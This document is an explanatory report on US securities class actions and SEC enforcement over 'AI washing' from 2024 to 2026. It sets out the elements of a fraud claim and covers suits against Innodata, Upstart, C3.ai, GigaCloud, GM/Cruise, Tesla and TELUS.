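# AI-washing securities class actions in the United States, 2024 to 2025

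## How an AI-washing suit works and what the SEC contributed

AI-washing securities class actions are lawsuits in which investors allege that a public company overstated what its artificial intelligence did or how much the company used it, or understated how much human labour it relied on. One or more investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares during the class period, a specified period when false statements allegedly inflated the price. The term "AI washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", an older word for exaggerated environmental claims. Plaintiffs sue under the general securities statutes of 1933 and 1934 because US law has no separate offence of AI washing.

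The suits became common after 2023 because of the AI boom. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors began to pay more for companies with a stake in AI, and executives responded by talking about AI on earnings calls and in annual reports. A share price that rises on a claim can drop when the claim looks doubtful, and a sharp drop gives shareholders the losses they need to bring a securities class action. The pattern is older than the AI boom. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by a law firm that defends companies in such suits, traces it through Theranos, whose blood analyser ran only a few of the advertised tests, and Nikola, whose promotional video showed a truck that was only rolling downhill.

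### The elements of a fraud claim

Investors usually sue under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the securities markets, wrote the rule to implement that section. In an invented example, a listed company tells investors in May that its AI prices every order, when in fact staff price the orders by hand. In November a research report reveals this, and the shares fall from $12 to $9 in a day. An investor who bought at $12 over the summer must prove falsity, materiality, scienter, reliance, loss causation and damages.

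Falsity means that the statement was untrue or misleading when the company made it. If the AI priced every order in May and broke down in August, the May statement was true, and the investor needs a later statement that was false or misleading. Half-truths also count, so a company that praises its pricing AI without mentioning the staff who redo its work may have misled people. The Supreme Court held in Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024) that pure silence does not count under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misstatements.

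A false statement is material if a reasonable investor would have thought it important. "Our AI prices every order" easily meets this test because it is specific and bears on costs. "Our AI is world-class" probably doesn't, because courts consider such praise puffery, meaning it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

Scienter is intent to deceive, or recklessness about whether the statement was true. An honest mistake, even a careless one, is not fraud. The investor therefore has to show what the executives knew, for example that the chief executive received weekly reports on the pricing staff or had approved their overtime.

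Most class actions would fail if each shareholder had to prove reliance by showing that they had heard the May statement. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs to presume reliance. The argument is that the price in an efficient market reflects public information, so anyone who bought at the market price relied indirectly on the false statement. Defendants can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement never affected the price.

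To prove loss causation, the investor must show that the falsehood caused the loss. If the company also cut its sales forecast on the day a report exposed the falsehood, the investor has to separate the effects of the two pieces of news. Proof is harder when the report comes from a short seller, an investor who profits when the price drops. Short sellers often work from public records, so a defendant can argue that, in an efficient market, the price already reflected everything in the report. A plaintiff who used market efficiency to prove reliance then has to explain why the price didn't already reflect the truth.

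Damages in the example are at most $3 a share. If the whole market fell 5 per cent that day, about 60 cents of the drop is due to the market rather than the AI, which leaves $2.40. By statute, damages also cannot exceed the price paid minus the average price over the 90 days after the correction. If the shares average $10 over those 90 days, someone who bought at $12 and held on can recover no more than $2. Someone who bought at $12 and sold at $12 before the report gets nothing, because the next buyer paid the same inflated price.

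### What a complaint must contain

Few plaintiffs prove these things at trial. The main contest is over a much earlier motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the complaint states no valid claim even if all the facts it alleges are true. Congress made that motion much harder for plaintiffs to survive with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which responded to criticism that lawyers sued whenever a share price dropped and then bargained for a settlement.

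Under the Act, a plaintiff must identify each misleading statement and explain why it was misleading, using specific facts. Alleging that "the company lied about its AI" is not enough, but it might be enough to allege that the chief executive said on the May earnings call that the AI priced every order, when forty clerks in the Ohio office set the prices, according to a former manager there. Complaints usually present such a manager as a confidential witness, unnamed but described in enough detail for the judge to see how that person would know.

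The facts must also support a "strong inference" of scienter. In Tellabs v. Makor (2007), the Supreme Court read this to mean an inference at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The judge weighs the two before anyone has testified. In the example, the innocent explanation is that engineers told the chief executive the system worked. This is easier to believe than an innocent explanation for invented sales, because an executive may honestly misunderstand how much an AI system does unaided.

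Forward-looking statements get special protection. "Our AI will price every order by next year" is protected if the company labelled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot show that the speaker actually knew it was false. Proof of recklessness is not enough. The present-tense claim that the AI prices every order is not protected in this way, so the parties argue a good deal about the tense of particular sentences.

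Finally, the Act normally halts discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony, until the judge rules on the motion to dismiss. The plaintiff has to describe the executives' state of mind without having seen their emails, so these complaints depend heavily on former employees, share sales by insiders and short sellers' research.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives some buyers an easier claim. If the sentence about pricing had appeared in the registration statement, the document a company files to sell new shares to the public, buyers of those shares would not need to prove scienter and generally would not need to prove reliance. The company is liable for a material falsehood even if everyone there believed it, but directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. The defendants also bear the burden on causation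 and must show that something else caused the loss. However, each plaintiff must trace their shares to that registration statement, which is simple just after an initial public offering but often impossible once older shares trade alongside the new ones.

A suit begins when a law firm files a first complaint, often within days of the price drop. The firm publishes a notice, and other investors have 60 days to ask to lead the case. The judge usually picks the one with the largest loss, whose lawyers then write a longer, amended complaint. The defendants then move to dismiss. If the judge dismisses without prejudice, the plaintiffs may try again with better facts, but a dismissal with prejudice ends the case unless they win on appeal. If the complaint survives, the case moves to discovery and then to a dispute over class certification, the ruling that lets one investor represent all the others.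 Most cases that get this far settle, on terms the judge must approve, and trials are very rare.

### The SEC's warnings and cases

On 5 December 2023, Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, cautioned public companies against exaggerating their use of AI (Jones Day, *SEC Chair Warns Against "AI Washing"*, 2023). At an event run by The Messenger, a news start-up, someone asked him whether small companies that hype their AI were close to misrepresentation. "Don't do it," Gensler replied, adding that companies should neither greenwash nor "AI wash" (Nelson, *SEC’s Gensler talks about ‘AI washing,’ related financial risks*, 2023). He also pointed to the existing duty of "full, fair and truthful" disclosure (American Bankruptcy Institute, *SEC Head Warns Against ‘AI Washing,’ the High-Tech Version of ‘Greenwashing’*).

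In a speech at Yale Law School on 13 February 2024, *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, Gensler (2024) said that companies need a reasonable basis for claims about their prospects and should tell investors what it is. He said companies might have to define what they mean by AI, state where they use it, and disclose whether they built it or bought it. Risk warnings should be specific to the company. All of this is ordinary disclosure law, and Gensler presented it that way, saying "the basics of good securities lawyering still apply".

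The first settlements followed on 18 March 2024. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, had falsely claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it fed client data into AI that picked investments. It also found that Global Predictions, of San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The firms paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) describes these as the SEC's first explicit AI-related actions against investment advisers. The SEC had already brought a fraud case involving AI in 2023, against Mina Tadrus and Tadrus Capital, which Gensler had cited in his Yale speech. When the SEC announced the settlements, its enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said that public companies "must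 also remain vigilant" about similar misstatements.

Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company listed on Nasdaq until September 2024, came closest to the invented example. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced a settlement with Presto over its AI for taking drive-through orders. Presto had told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's order, as quoted by Cooley PubCo (2025), staff had to enter every order in the original version and about 70 per cent of orders in a more advanced one. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that contractors in a Philippine call centre made the app's supposedly automatic purchases. Quinn Emanuel called this the first AI-disclosure case heading for trial instead of settlement. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026),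 settled in August 2026, mostly concerned revenue forecasts, valuations and a nonexistent customer waiting list.

SEC enforcement as a whole has shrunk since the warnings. The SEC (2026) reported 348 actions in total for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives totals of 583 for fiscal 2024 and 456 for fiscal 2025. But the agency created a unit in 2025 whose remit includes AI fraud, and in October 2026 the current enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the SEC was examining what AI companies disclose to investors (Prentice, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 2026).

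### Whether plaintiffs drew on the SEC

The shareholders who sued Innodata, a data-engineering company, did not rely on the SEC's statements about AI washing, at least on paper. They filed in February 2024, before the SEC had settled with Delphia and Global Predictions. The Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violation of the Federal Securities Laws*, the firm's posted text of the Innodata complaint, does not use the term "AI washing" or cite any warning from Gensler, though he had given his Yale speech only days earlier. Its vivid language ("smoke and mirrors") comes from a short seller. Law firms writing to corporate clients, by contrast, put "AI washing" in their headlines. One early complaint is thin evidence about later ones, which had more SEC material to quote, but it does show that plaintiffs could bring such a case without any.

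Quoting the SEC would not have helped plaintiffs much. A speech about companies in general contains no facts about what one company's software did, so it cannot show that the company's claims were false. It also reveals nothing about a particular company that could explain a fall in its shares. Gensler's views were personal, as he noted at the start of the Yale speech, and do not bind courts. A plaintiff might argue that executives who kept boasting after December 2023 had fair warning that the SEC objected to false claims about AI, but that would not show they knew their own claims were false.

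The settlements are only a little more useful, because the SEC has less to prove than shareholders do. It does not have to show reliance or investor losses, and often does not have to show scienter. The SEC charged Delphia and Global Predictions under Sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Investment Advisers Act, which require only negligence and do not allow shareholders to sue for damages. NYU SEED, a database of SEC actions, lists the Presto charges as reporting violations and a violation of Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which also requires only negligence. It lists no charge under Section 10(b). A shareholder suing Presto on the same facts could still lose for failing to show scienter.

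One view is that SEC enforcement prompts private suits because it shows lawyers where to look, and news of an investigation can itself lower a share price and create the loss to sue over. Another is that private suits fill a gap, since the SEC brings few cases and its penalties can be tiny compared with shareholders' losses. The second view fits the AI cases somewhat better. Delphia, Global Predictions, Nate and GenesisAI had no exchange-listed shares, so the SEC was mostly pursuing companies that a typical class action would never reach, and leaving listed ones to their shareholders. The fall in total enforcement adds little to the argument because the totals do not separate out AI cases.

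Sometimes neither the class action nor the SEC investigation prompts the other. Shares in iLearningEngines, a seller of AI training software, fell 54 per cent after a critical report in August 2024, and CFO Dive lists investigations by the SEC and the Justice Department alongside investor class actions. Miller & Chevalier (2026), counsel to the former chief executive, announced in March 2026 that a court had dismissed a class action with prejudice for failing to plead actionable misstatements, scienter, loss causation or standing. In April the Justice Department announced criminal charges against him. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged fraud as conventional and quotes prosecutors as saying that "the truly artificial part" of the story was the company's customers and revenues. The two outcomes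 are only roughly comparable, because an indictment and a civil complaint face different tests, but prosecutors could subpoena the company's records before they charged anyone, while the shareholders had to plead their case without them.

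## The suits against Innodata, Upstart and C3.ai

Innodata, like iLearningEngines, faced a short seller's report, a class action and a criminal investigation within a few months. Prosecutors closed the Innodata investigation without bringing charges, and a judge later dismissed the class action. Innodata's is the clearest case of alleged AI washing of the three, because shareholders claimed that the company had no viable AI. Upstart's shareholders accepted that its AI existed but claimed that it worked less well than the company had said. The suits against C3.ai have little to do with whether its AI worked.

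### Innodata's claims and the Wolfpack report

Innodata, a New Jersey company, had for decades sold data work that offshore staff did by hand. From 2019 its chief executive, Jack Abuhoff, presented it as an AI business. The complaint posted by Rosen Law Firm quotes several of his statements. In November 2019 he told investors that AI built for internal use had removed "several million dollars of costs of manual human labor". In March 2021 he introduced Goldengate, a platform for extracting information from documents, as "truly state of the art". By February 2023 he was saying that Goldengate used the same underlying neural-network architecture as GPT, the OpenAI model family behind ChatGPT.

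"State of the art" is close to puffery, which makes it harder to attack than the claims about labour savings and architecture. Those are matters of fact that someone with access to the company's records could check.

On 15 February 2024 Wolfpack Research, a short-selling firm, published a report calling Innodata "a deteriorating, manual data-entry business driven by offshore labor, not innovation". Karaahmetovic (2024), writing for Investing.com the same day, summarised Wolfpack's evidence that Innodata had spent only $4.4 million on research and development in five years and, in 2023, less on research than on press releases promoting its AI. *Innodata Inc*, a notice from the plaintiffs' firm Glancy Law, quotes Wolfpack's findings that 96 per cent of the workforce was overseas and that the average employee generated less than $20,000 of revenue a year.

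The complaint, which drew heavily on Wolfpack, also said that the unit that supposedly developed Goldengate had eight employees at the time, and that at least four had since left. Innodata had no chief technology officer, and its full-time offshore workforce had grown by about 15 per cent since 2019, when it supposedly began to use AI. A senior former employee told Wolfpack that the AI was "smoke and mirrors", and another compared the company's account of it to "putting lipstick on a pig".

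All this makes it likely that people did most of Innodata's work, but it is weaker evidence that the AI didn't exist. Eight people can build working software, and an offshore workforce can grow because orders increase, even if each order needs less labour than before. The former employees' remarks are the most direct evidence, but they are figures of speech from unnamed people, and they don't identify which product failed or what it failed to do.

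Wolfpack disclosed its bet against the shares, writing "We are short Innodata" in a post quoted by TipRanks' *Wolfpack short ‘deteriorating’ Innodata, says management ‘pumping’ AI promise*. That position gave Wolfpack no financial reason to look for evidence in the company's favour, though it doesn't make the report wrong. Innodata's shares fell 30.5 per cent that day, from $12.26 to $8.52.

### The shareholders' case and the government inquiries

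Six days later an investor, David D'Agostino, sued in federal court in New Jersey on behalf of people who had bought the shares between 9 May 2019 and 14 February 2024. A Law360 (2024) article described the alleged behaviour as identical to the AI washing the SEC had warned against.

To show scienter, the complaint also cited share sales by Innodata's executives and directors, who had sold about $16 million of stock since 2020, $13 million of it in the nine months before the suit. On 29 August 2023 the company announced that an expanded partnership might add $10 million in annualised revenue, and Abuhoff and the board's chairman sold about $3.2 million of stock the same day. These sales suggest a motive for talking up the business in 2023. They are much weaker evidence of intent behind statements from 2019 or 2021, which the class period of almost five years also covered. Executives with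 cheap shares also tend to sell after a price rise, whether or not they caused it dishonestly.

The SEC and the Justice Department also investigated Innodata, according to the company's quarterly report for April to June 2025. In March 2024 the SEC asked Innodata to preserve documents. The Justice Department served a grand jury subpoena in August, and the SEC served its own in September. Innodata believed that the requests concerned the conduct alleged in the class action. On 12 June 2025 the Justice Department told the company that it had closed its investigation. The SEC also told Innodata that it had finished its investigation and did not intend to recommend enforcement action.

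Agencies drop inquiries for many reasons, including a shortage of staff, and neither agency declared Innodata's statements true. Still, the outcome counts somewhat in the company's favour, because both agencies could subpoena internal documents and the SEC can bring some charges without proving scienter.

The court appointed a lead plaintiff in the class action on 30 October 2024, eight months after the first complaint, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a public database of such suits. The plaintiff filed an amended complaint in January 2025 and another in April, which Innodata said corrected typographical errors. The company moved to dismiss that complaint the next day.

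Innodata's main defence was that it had disclosed its use of human labour. In its reply brief, quoted in MLex's *Innodata files reply in support of dismissing investors' amended US claims* (2025), the company argued that the plaintiff had conceded this, and had also conceded that Innodata disclosed its low research spending. According to the company, this left only the claim that it "had no AI whatsoever".

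That is the defendant's description of its opponent's case, so it calls for some caution, but the original complaint supports it. The complaint quotes Abuhoff as saying in May 2019 that Innodata was learning to "mix AI with human expertise", and as speaking in May 2021 of "humans in the loop". Investors on those calls would have known that people still did part of the work, though not how large a part.

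### Why the judge dismissed the Innodata suit

Judge Jamel Semper dismissed the suit against Innodata on 27 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Innodata Defeats Investor Suit Over ‘Rudimentary’ AI Offerings* (2026), the judge found that the lead plaintiff had undercut his own allegation that Innodata had no AI. His confidential witnesses, who were former employees, acknowledged that the company had at least one functional AI product.

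A single working AI product would defeat a claim that a company has no AI, but not necessarily a claim that it exaggerated what its AI can do. If a company says that its AI handles nine documents in ten and the true figure is one in ten, the statement is badly false even though the AI works. The Innodata plaintiff could have alleged exaggeration instead, but he would then have had to show how the company's statements misled investors who already knew about the offshore staff and the small research budget.

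Bloomberg Law reported that Semper also found the witnesses' accounts too vague to show that the company and its executives had falsely promoted its AI. MLex's *Innodata gets investor's amended US claims dismissed* (2026) adds that the complaint contained too little detail to infer that the former employees had the knowledge attributed to them. A former data-entry worker, for instance, may know that a team typed in records by hand without knowing what software another team used.

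Semper also found scienter and loss causation inadequately pleaded, according to *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026). Because the complaint didn't adequately plead that the statements were false, it could hardly show that executives knew they were. Loss causation is a separate problem, because better witnesses from inside Innodata might explain how Goldengate worked but could not explain why the shares fell in February 2024.

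The dismissal was without prejudice, but Innodata's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for January to March records the ruling and mentions no new complaint in the case.

Wolfpack had said that Innodata's business was decaying and that the company lacked the money to move into AI. But Innodata later reported revenue of $90.1 million for the first quarter of 2026, up from $58.3 million a year earlier, and net income of $14.9 million. Revenue had also risen by $25.8 million between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, and Innodata attributed $25.2 million of that increase to the division whose services include creating and labelling training data for AI developers. Wolfpack seems to have been wrong about demand for this work. The growth does not show how good Goldengate was, however, since customers may have been paying mainly for skilled people.

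A new class action has since begun. In December 2026 several law firms, including Robbins Geller in its *INOD INVESTOR NOTICE* (2026), advertised for investors to lead it, and Hagens Berman's *INOD Stock Alert* (2026) gives a deadline of 1 February 2027. The suit must be separate from the D'Agostino case, which has had a lead plaintiff since 2024. Innodata's shares had dropped more than 20 per cent before the market opened on 27 October, according to SueWallSt's *Innodata Investigation Notice* (2026), but the drop alone does not show that the new suit concerns AI washing. The shares still opened at $48.40, about four times their price the day before Wolfpack's report.

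### Upstart and the 2022 downturn

Upstart runs an online lending platform that uses AI to estimate how likely applicants are to repay. Banks and credit unions pay fees to use the platform. Upstart is supposed to pass the loans on to those lenders or to other investors, so that it carries little credit risk itself.

The suit against Upstart began in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before SEC officials began warning about AI washing. According to BLB&G's *Shareholder Alert* (2022), a notice from one of the plaintiffs' law firms, Upstart had repeatedly told investors that its models judged loans far better than traditional methods. It also said that the models would handle a recession "far better than a traditional system would" and that the company would fund only a limited number of loans itself.

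On 9 May 2022 Upstart reported holding about $604 million of loans, up from $261 million a quarter earlier. It also cut its revenue forecast for the year by $150 million. The shares fell 56 per cent the next day, from $77.13 to $33.61.

The shareholders alleged that as interest rates and inflation rose, Upstart's AI model failed to assess credit risk properly and approved weaker borrowers. Upstart then had to use its own money to maintain its lending volume, they said, which exposed it to the risk it had told investors it would avoid.

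At the time, Upstart said instead that rising interest rates and consumer delinquencies had reduced the share of applications that became loans, and that it had used its balance sheet as "a market clearing mechanism". This is plausible. When rates rise, investors want a higher return on any loan, so even a model that ranks borrowers perfectly can leave a platform with loans that nobody will buy at the old price. But Upstart had claimed an advantage in those conditions, and its explanation doesn't refute the allegation that the model performed poorly in them.

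The first plaintiff dropped his case in California in July 2022, and the litigation continued in the Southern District of Ohio. On 29 September 2023, Chief Judge Algenon Marbley granted Upstart's motion to dismiss in part. *A Win for Investment Funds and Sponsors* (Mundiya, Hussein and colleagues, 2023) reports that the case could go forward on some of the alleged misstatements and puts the damages sought at more than $2.2 billion. Mundiya, Hussein and their colleagues are lawyers at Willkie Farr, which represented another defendant, the investment firm Third Point.

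Third Point had owned 20 per cent of Upstart and had an employee on its board. The plaintiffs alleged that it sold its stake before the truth about the AI model came out. Marbley dismissed all the claims against it, holding that it had not made the disputed statements and did not control the company. An early backer can therefore profit from selling shares at an inflated price without being liable for what the company said about its AI.

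Unlike Innodata's shareholders, Upstart's did not have to prove that a technology was missing. They could compare the claim that Upstart's model would do well in a downturn with what happened in one. The figures came from Upstart's own results, so nobody could dismiss them as a short seller's invention. This probably made the complaint easier to write, although the plaintiffs still had to show what executives knew when they praised the model.

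The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse records that the court certified the class in the Upstart suit on 27 March 2025. The case went much further than Innodata's, which never got past the motion to dismiss, and the Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing at its last review, in June 2025. Certification increased the damages Upstart could face, but it did not establish that any statement was false.

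The 2022 suit counts as AI washing in the broad sense of overstating what an AI system can do. It doesn't resemble the SEC's case against Presto, in which staff did work that the company had attributed to its AI system.

### Upstart's Model 22

Upstart's shareholders sued again on 7 April 2026, in the Northern District of California, over a newer version of the lending model. They allege that this version overreacted to signs of a worsening economy, whereas the 2022 complaint alleged that the model failed to account for one.

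The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about lawsuits against company directors and officers, recounts the events behind the Upstart suit. Upstart launched Model 22 in May 2025 and said that the model's accuracy would raise approval rates and therefore revenue. It raised its full-year revenue forecast that month and again in August. On 4 November it reported quarterly revenue below its own forecast and lowered its outlook. Executives said that Model 22 had "overreacted" to signals about the economy and approved fewer loans as a result. Upstart's shares fell about 10 per cent.

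Upstart itself blamed its AI model for the bad quarter, which gives the plaintiffs an unusually direct admission. The admission helps them show loss causation and makes the link between the model and revenue hard to deny. It is less useful for showing falsity, because a model that overreacted between July and September may have been working well in May, when Upstart first praised it.

Executives also said that they had "knowingly" calibrated the model to be more conservative about credit. The plaintiffs may present this as evidence of scienter, but choosing a cautious setting is an ordinary business decision, and an executive could make it without realising how far revenue would fall. The revenue forecasts also have the legal protection given to forward-looking statements.

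The D&O Diary counted the Upstart suit as the eighth AI-related securities suit of 2026 and acknowledged that readers might consider it AI washing. The label is defensible because the shareholders allege that Upstart overstated the accuracy of its Model 22. But the model was real and was making lending decisions. Many companies have faced similar suits after a new product disappointed, and this one would look much the same if Model 22 were a conventional statistical formula.

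### C3.ai's partnership and its chief executive

C3.ai, which sells AI software to large organisations, listed its shares in December 2020. An older suit, from 2022, concerns its partnership with Baker Hughes, an oilfield-services company that was one of its most important sources of business. In March 2026 a Section 11 claim, which doesn't require scienter, survived, but the later fraud claims failed. The central dispute is about how the partnership was going. If C3.ai misdescribed it, investors were misled about sales, even if the software worked well.

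The second C3.ai suit, Liggett, has even less to do with AI washing. On 8 August 2025, C3.ai announced that quarterly revenue would be about $70 million, when it had forecast at least $100 million. The chief executive, Thomas Siebel, had been seriously ill and said his health had affected sales. The shares lost about a quarter of their value on the next trading day. Shareholders sued that month, alleging that C3.ai had kept issuing confident sales forecasts while playing down the effect of Siebel's condition on its ability to close deals. The court dismissed the suit on 14 July 2026.

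The Liggett allegations don't depend on AI. A company in any industry could face the same suit if its chief executive were also its best salesman and fell ill. Trackers and commentators may still count the case as AI-related because the defendant sells AI and has "AI" in its name. The dismissal is therefore poor evidence of how judges treat claims that a company's AI was fake.

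## How courts ruled on other companies' claims about AI

In several other suits, judges did have to decide whether a company had misdescribed its AI. Investors in GigaCloud, General Motors and Tesla sued in 2023, before the SEC's first AI-washing settlements. Investors in UiPath, Vicor and TELUS International followed in 2024 and 2025. Every ruling described here came on a motion to dismiss or on an appeal from one.

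### Whether people did the work

GigaCloud, which runs an online marketplace, told investors that it used "complex AI software" in its technology, and its initial public offering documents described AI in its logistics. Shareholders alleged that the company "relied on manual computations" and needed 100 IT employees to maintain them. On 27 January 2025, Judge Jesse Furman of the Southern District of New York allowed this claim to proceed. According to Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025), he largely credited the allegations because confidential witnesses from the IT and supply-chain staff supported them.

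Judge Furman treated GigaCloud's general praise of its technology as puffery, but not its specific statements about using AI, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *Southern District Of New York Grants In Part And Denies In Part* (2025). He dismissed claims over the company's statements about its marketplace revenue because the shareholders had not plausibly alleged that those statements were false.

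The AI claim was easier to plead than most because the shareholders brought it under the Securities Act, including Section 11, and so did not need to plead scienter. GigaCloud argued that something else had caused the loss. Furman held that this defence could not succeed at this stage, partly because the shareholders had adequately alleged that short sellers' reports gave the market new information, even if the reports drew on public records.

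The General Motors case was harder because the cars did drive with nobody at the wheel. GM and Cruise, its majority-owned robotaxi company, had called them "fully driverless". Shareholders alleged that Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per vehicle and that these workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to Judge Shalina Kumar's opinion of 28 March 2025 (*In re*, FindLaw).

Kumar, who sits in the Eastern District of Michigan, dismissed the "fully driverless" claims. She held that a reasonable investor would take the phrase to mean the car had no safety driver on board. GM's executives had explained it that way, and one had said it meant "[n]o driver in the car". Cruise's safety report and the press had described the remote operators, and California's regulations provided for them. The staffing figures therefore didn't contradict the statement.

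Kumar took a different view of a statement by Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, who said in October 2021 that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". A remote operator is outside the car but still in the loop, so she held that an investor could reasonably take Ammann to mean that the cars needed no human input at all. The defendants had also made no argument about whether this statement was false, which helped the shareholders.

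Kumar dismissed the claims over Ammann's phrase because the shareholders had not adequately pleaded scienter. They had not linked Ammann to any report or database showing how often people intervened. He may well have known how often, since he ran the company, but Kumar would not infer it from his position and his weekly talks with GM's chief executive. Law360 reports that the court declined to dismiss these claims, but that is right only about falsity, which Kumar addressed earlier in the opinion.

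### Whether self-driving cars performed as described

GM and Cruise had also told investors that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy. The term comes from an engineering society's scale of driving automation and has a definition that a judge can apply. A Level 4 system must do all the driving in the conditions it covers and, if it can't continue, bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

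Shareholders alleged that Cruise's cars met neither requirement. The cars stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles and had to wait for employees to fetch them. Remote staff directed them 2 to 4 per cent of the time, for example by telling them to reverse or make a U-turn. The defendants replied that a stalled car had performed the required stop. Kumar held that this was a factual dispute she could not settle on a motion to dismiss, and that the shareholders had adequately pleaded falsity.

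The remote operators helped defeat the claim about "fully driverless" because Cruise had disclosed them, which settled what the phrase meant. They supported the claim about Level 4 because disclosing them could not change that term's definition. According to Law360 (2026), the opinion sharply distinguishes plain English from technical terms. Precision probably matters more than jargon, because Kumar found that "the human out of the loop", which is fairly plain English, could also be false.

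Whether a Level 4 claim survived depended on who had made the statement. Kyle Vogt, who succeeded Ammann, received monthly reports on how often remote operators intervened. Senior staff briefed him on the most serious safety risks, and according to one former employee, he got calls about malfunctioning cars "almost every night". Kumar thought it would be naive to attribute Vogt's statements to optimism. Gil West, Cruise's chief operating officer, had seen much of the same material. Kumar let the claims proceed against Vogt, West and Cruise.

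Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly updates. Judge Kumar held that these facts were too general to show that Barra knew about the failed stops or the remote driving, and dismissed the Level 4 claims against Barra, two other GM executives and GM itself. The ruling makes sense under pleading standards, but it favours executives who hear about a technology only in summary.

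Loss causation was comparatively easy to show. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. On 8 November Cruise recalled its whole fleet, and GM's shares fell nearly 3 per cent. Kumar also let shareholders pursue Cruise and Vogt for telling the media that the car had stopped on impact, without mentioning the dragging. This claim concerns an alleged cover-up of an accident, which a company could attempt with any product.

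Kumar also let claims over statements about commercial readiness proceed because the defendants didn't challenge them until their reply briefs, which she considered too late. In one of these statements, from March 2022, Vogt said that, technically, "there's basically zero incremental work to get to revenue". Kumar later reconsidered and dismissed all remaining claims against GM and its officers, who had not made the statements themselves, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers, Paul, Weiss.

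Barra had also said that Cruise's cars were already safer than a human driver. Shareholders disputed this, calculating that if all drivers crashed at Cruise's rate, cars would hit children more than 27 times a day. Kumar dismissed the claim because the shareholders gave no matching figure for human drivers, and without one, 27 could be better or worse than the human record. Public crash statistics might have supplied a comparison, although Cruise's cars drove mostly on city streets, where a fair baseline is harder to find.

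Kumar cited a ruling in Tesla's favor on this point. Shareholders alleged that the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misrepresented the safety, abilities and progress of its driver-assistance technology between 2019 and 2023. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the Northern District of California dismissed their suit without prejudice on 30 September 2024, as Stempel (2024) reported for Reuters. The shareholders appealed and lost on 2 December 2025.

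The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) depended largely on what Musk had said about Tesla's technology. He had called it "capable of zero intervention drives", but the three judges held that this didn't mean Tesla had reached full autonomy, because he had also said that he still had to intervene. They read his statements about safety as comparing a driver who has the technology with a driver who doesn't, not as saying that the car drove better alone, because Tesla had told customers that the system needed an attentive driver.

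Musk had also predicted when Tesla would achieve full autonomy. The judges found that at least four of his eight predictions were plainly opinions and that the shareholders had not shown he didn't believe them, since missing deadlines, even repeatedly, doesn't prove he was lying when he set them.

None of the Tesla shareholders' witnesses could say what Musk knew. One had said that people in the Autopilot department "absolutely" knew the statements were exaggerated, which Martínez-Olguín found too vague. The appeal judges accepted that two witnesses had described things they saw themselves, but held that the shareholders were speculating about what Musk had learned and when. His boast of being deeply involved in the engineering was not enough to show what he knew. Kumar distinguished the Tesla case from Cruise's because Cruise's shareholders had identified the databases and monthly reports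 available to Vogt and West.

Tesla had warned that development might go more slowly than planned, and the Ninth Circuit also counted this against an inference of fraud. That warning is a good defense against the claims about deadlines but a weaker one against the claims about what the cars could already do.

The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts. The panel refused to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). Tesla still relied on its victory in April when it asked a court to dismiss a newer investor suit over self-driving, arguing that it had already beaten "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, 2026).

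### Whether a company had AI of its own

TELUS International ran customer service and content moderation for other businesses. In 2020 it began expanding into AI through acquisitions, starting with a company that labelled training data. In October 2023 it launched Fuel iX, which it described as "backed by the power of generative AI". Shareholders alleged that Fuel iX was just ChatGPT with a TELUS-branded interface and that it earned nothing. The shares fell 18 per cent in May 2024 and 36 per cent in August, after weak results and lower forecasts.

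Judge Victor Marrero dismissed *Sarria v. TELUS International (CDA) Inc* on 11 August 2026 (Marrero, 2026). He accepted for the sake of argument that Fuel iX ran on another company's model, but found that this did not contradict anything TELUS had said. TELUS had claimed to have "proprietary tools" and a "proprietary platform", both of which a company can build around someone else's model, and had never claimed to have built a generative model itself. Gensler had suggested in 2024 that companies might have to disclose whether they built or bought their AI, but TELUS's shareholders could not win simply by showing that the company had bought AI from someone else.

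The shareholders' witnesses didn't help their case much. One had worked for an affiliate and left before the class period began. The other three came from WillowTree, a software firm that TELUS had acquired, and mostly described that division. One WillowTree engineer knew of no working AI product there, but Marrero held that this could not show that TELUS as a whole had none. The shareholders had also conceded that TELUS's data labelling and pilot projects were AI products, and they described another witness as selling AI services to clients. Innodata's shareholders weakened their own case in much the same way.

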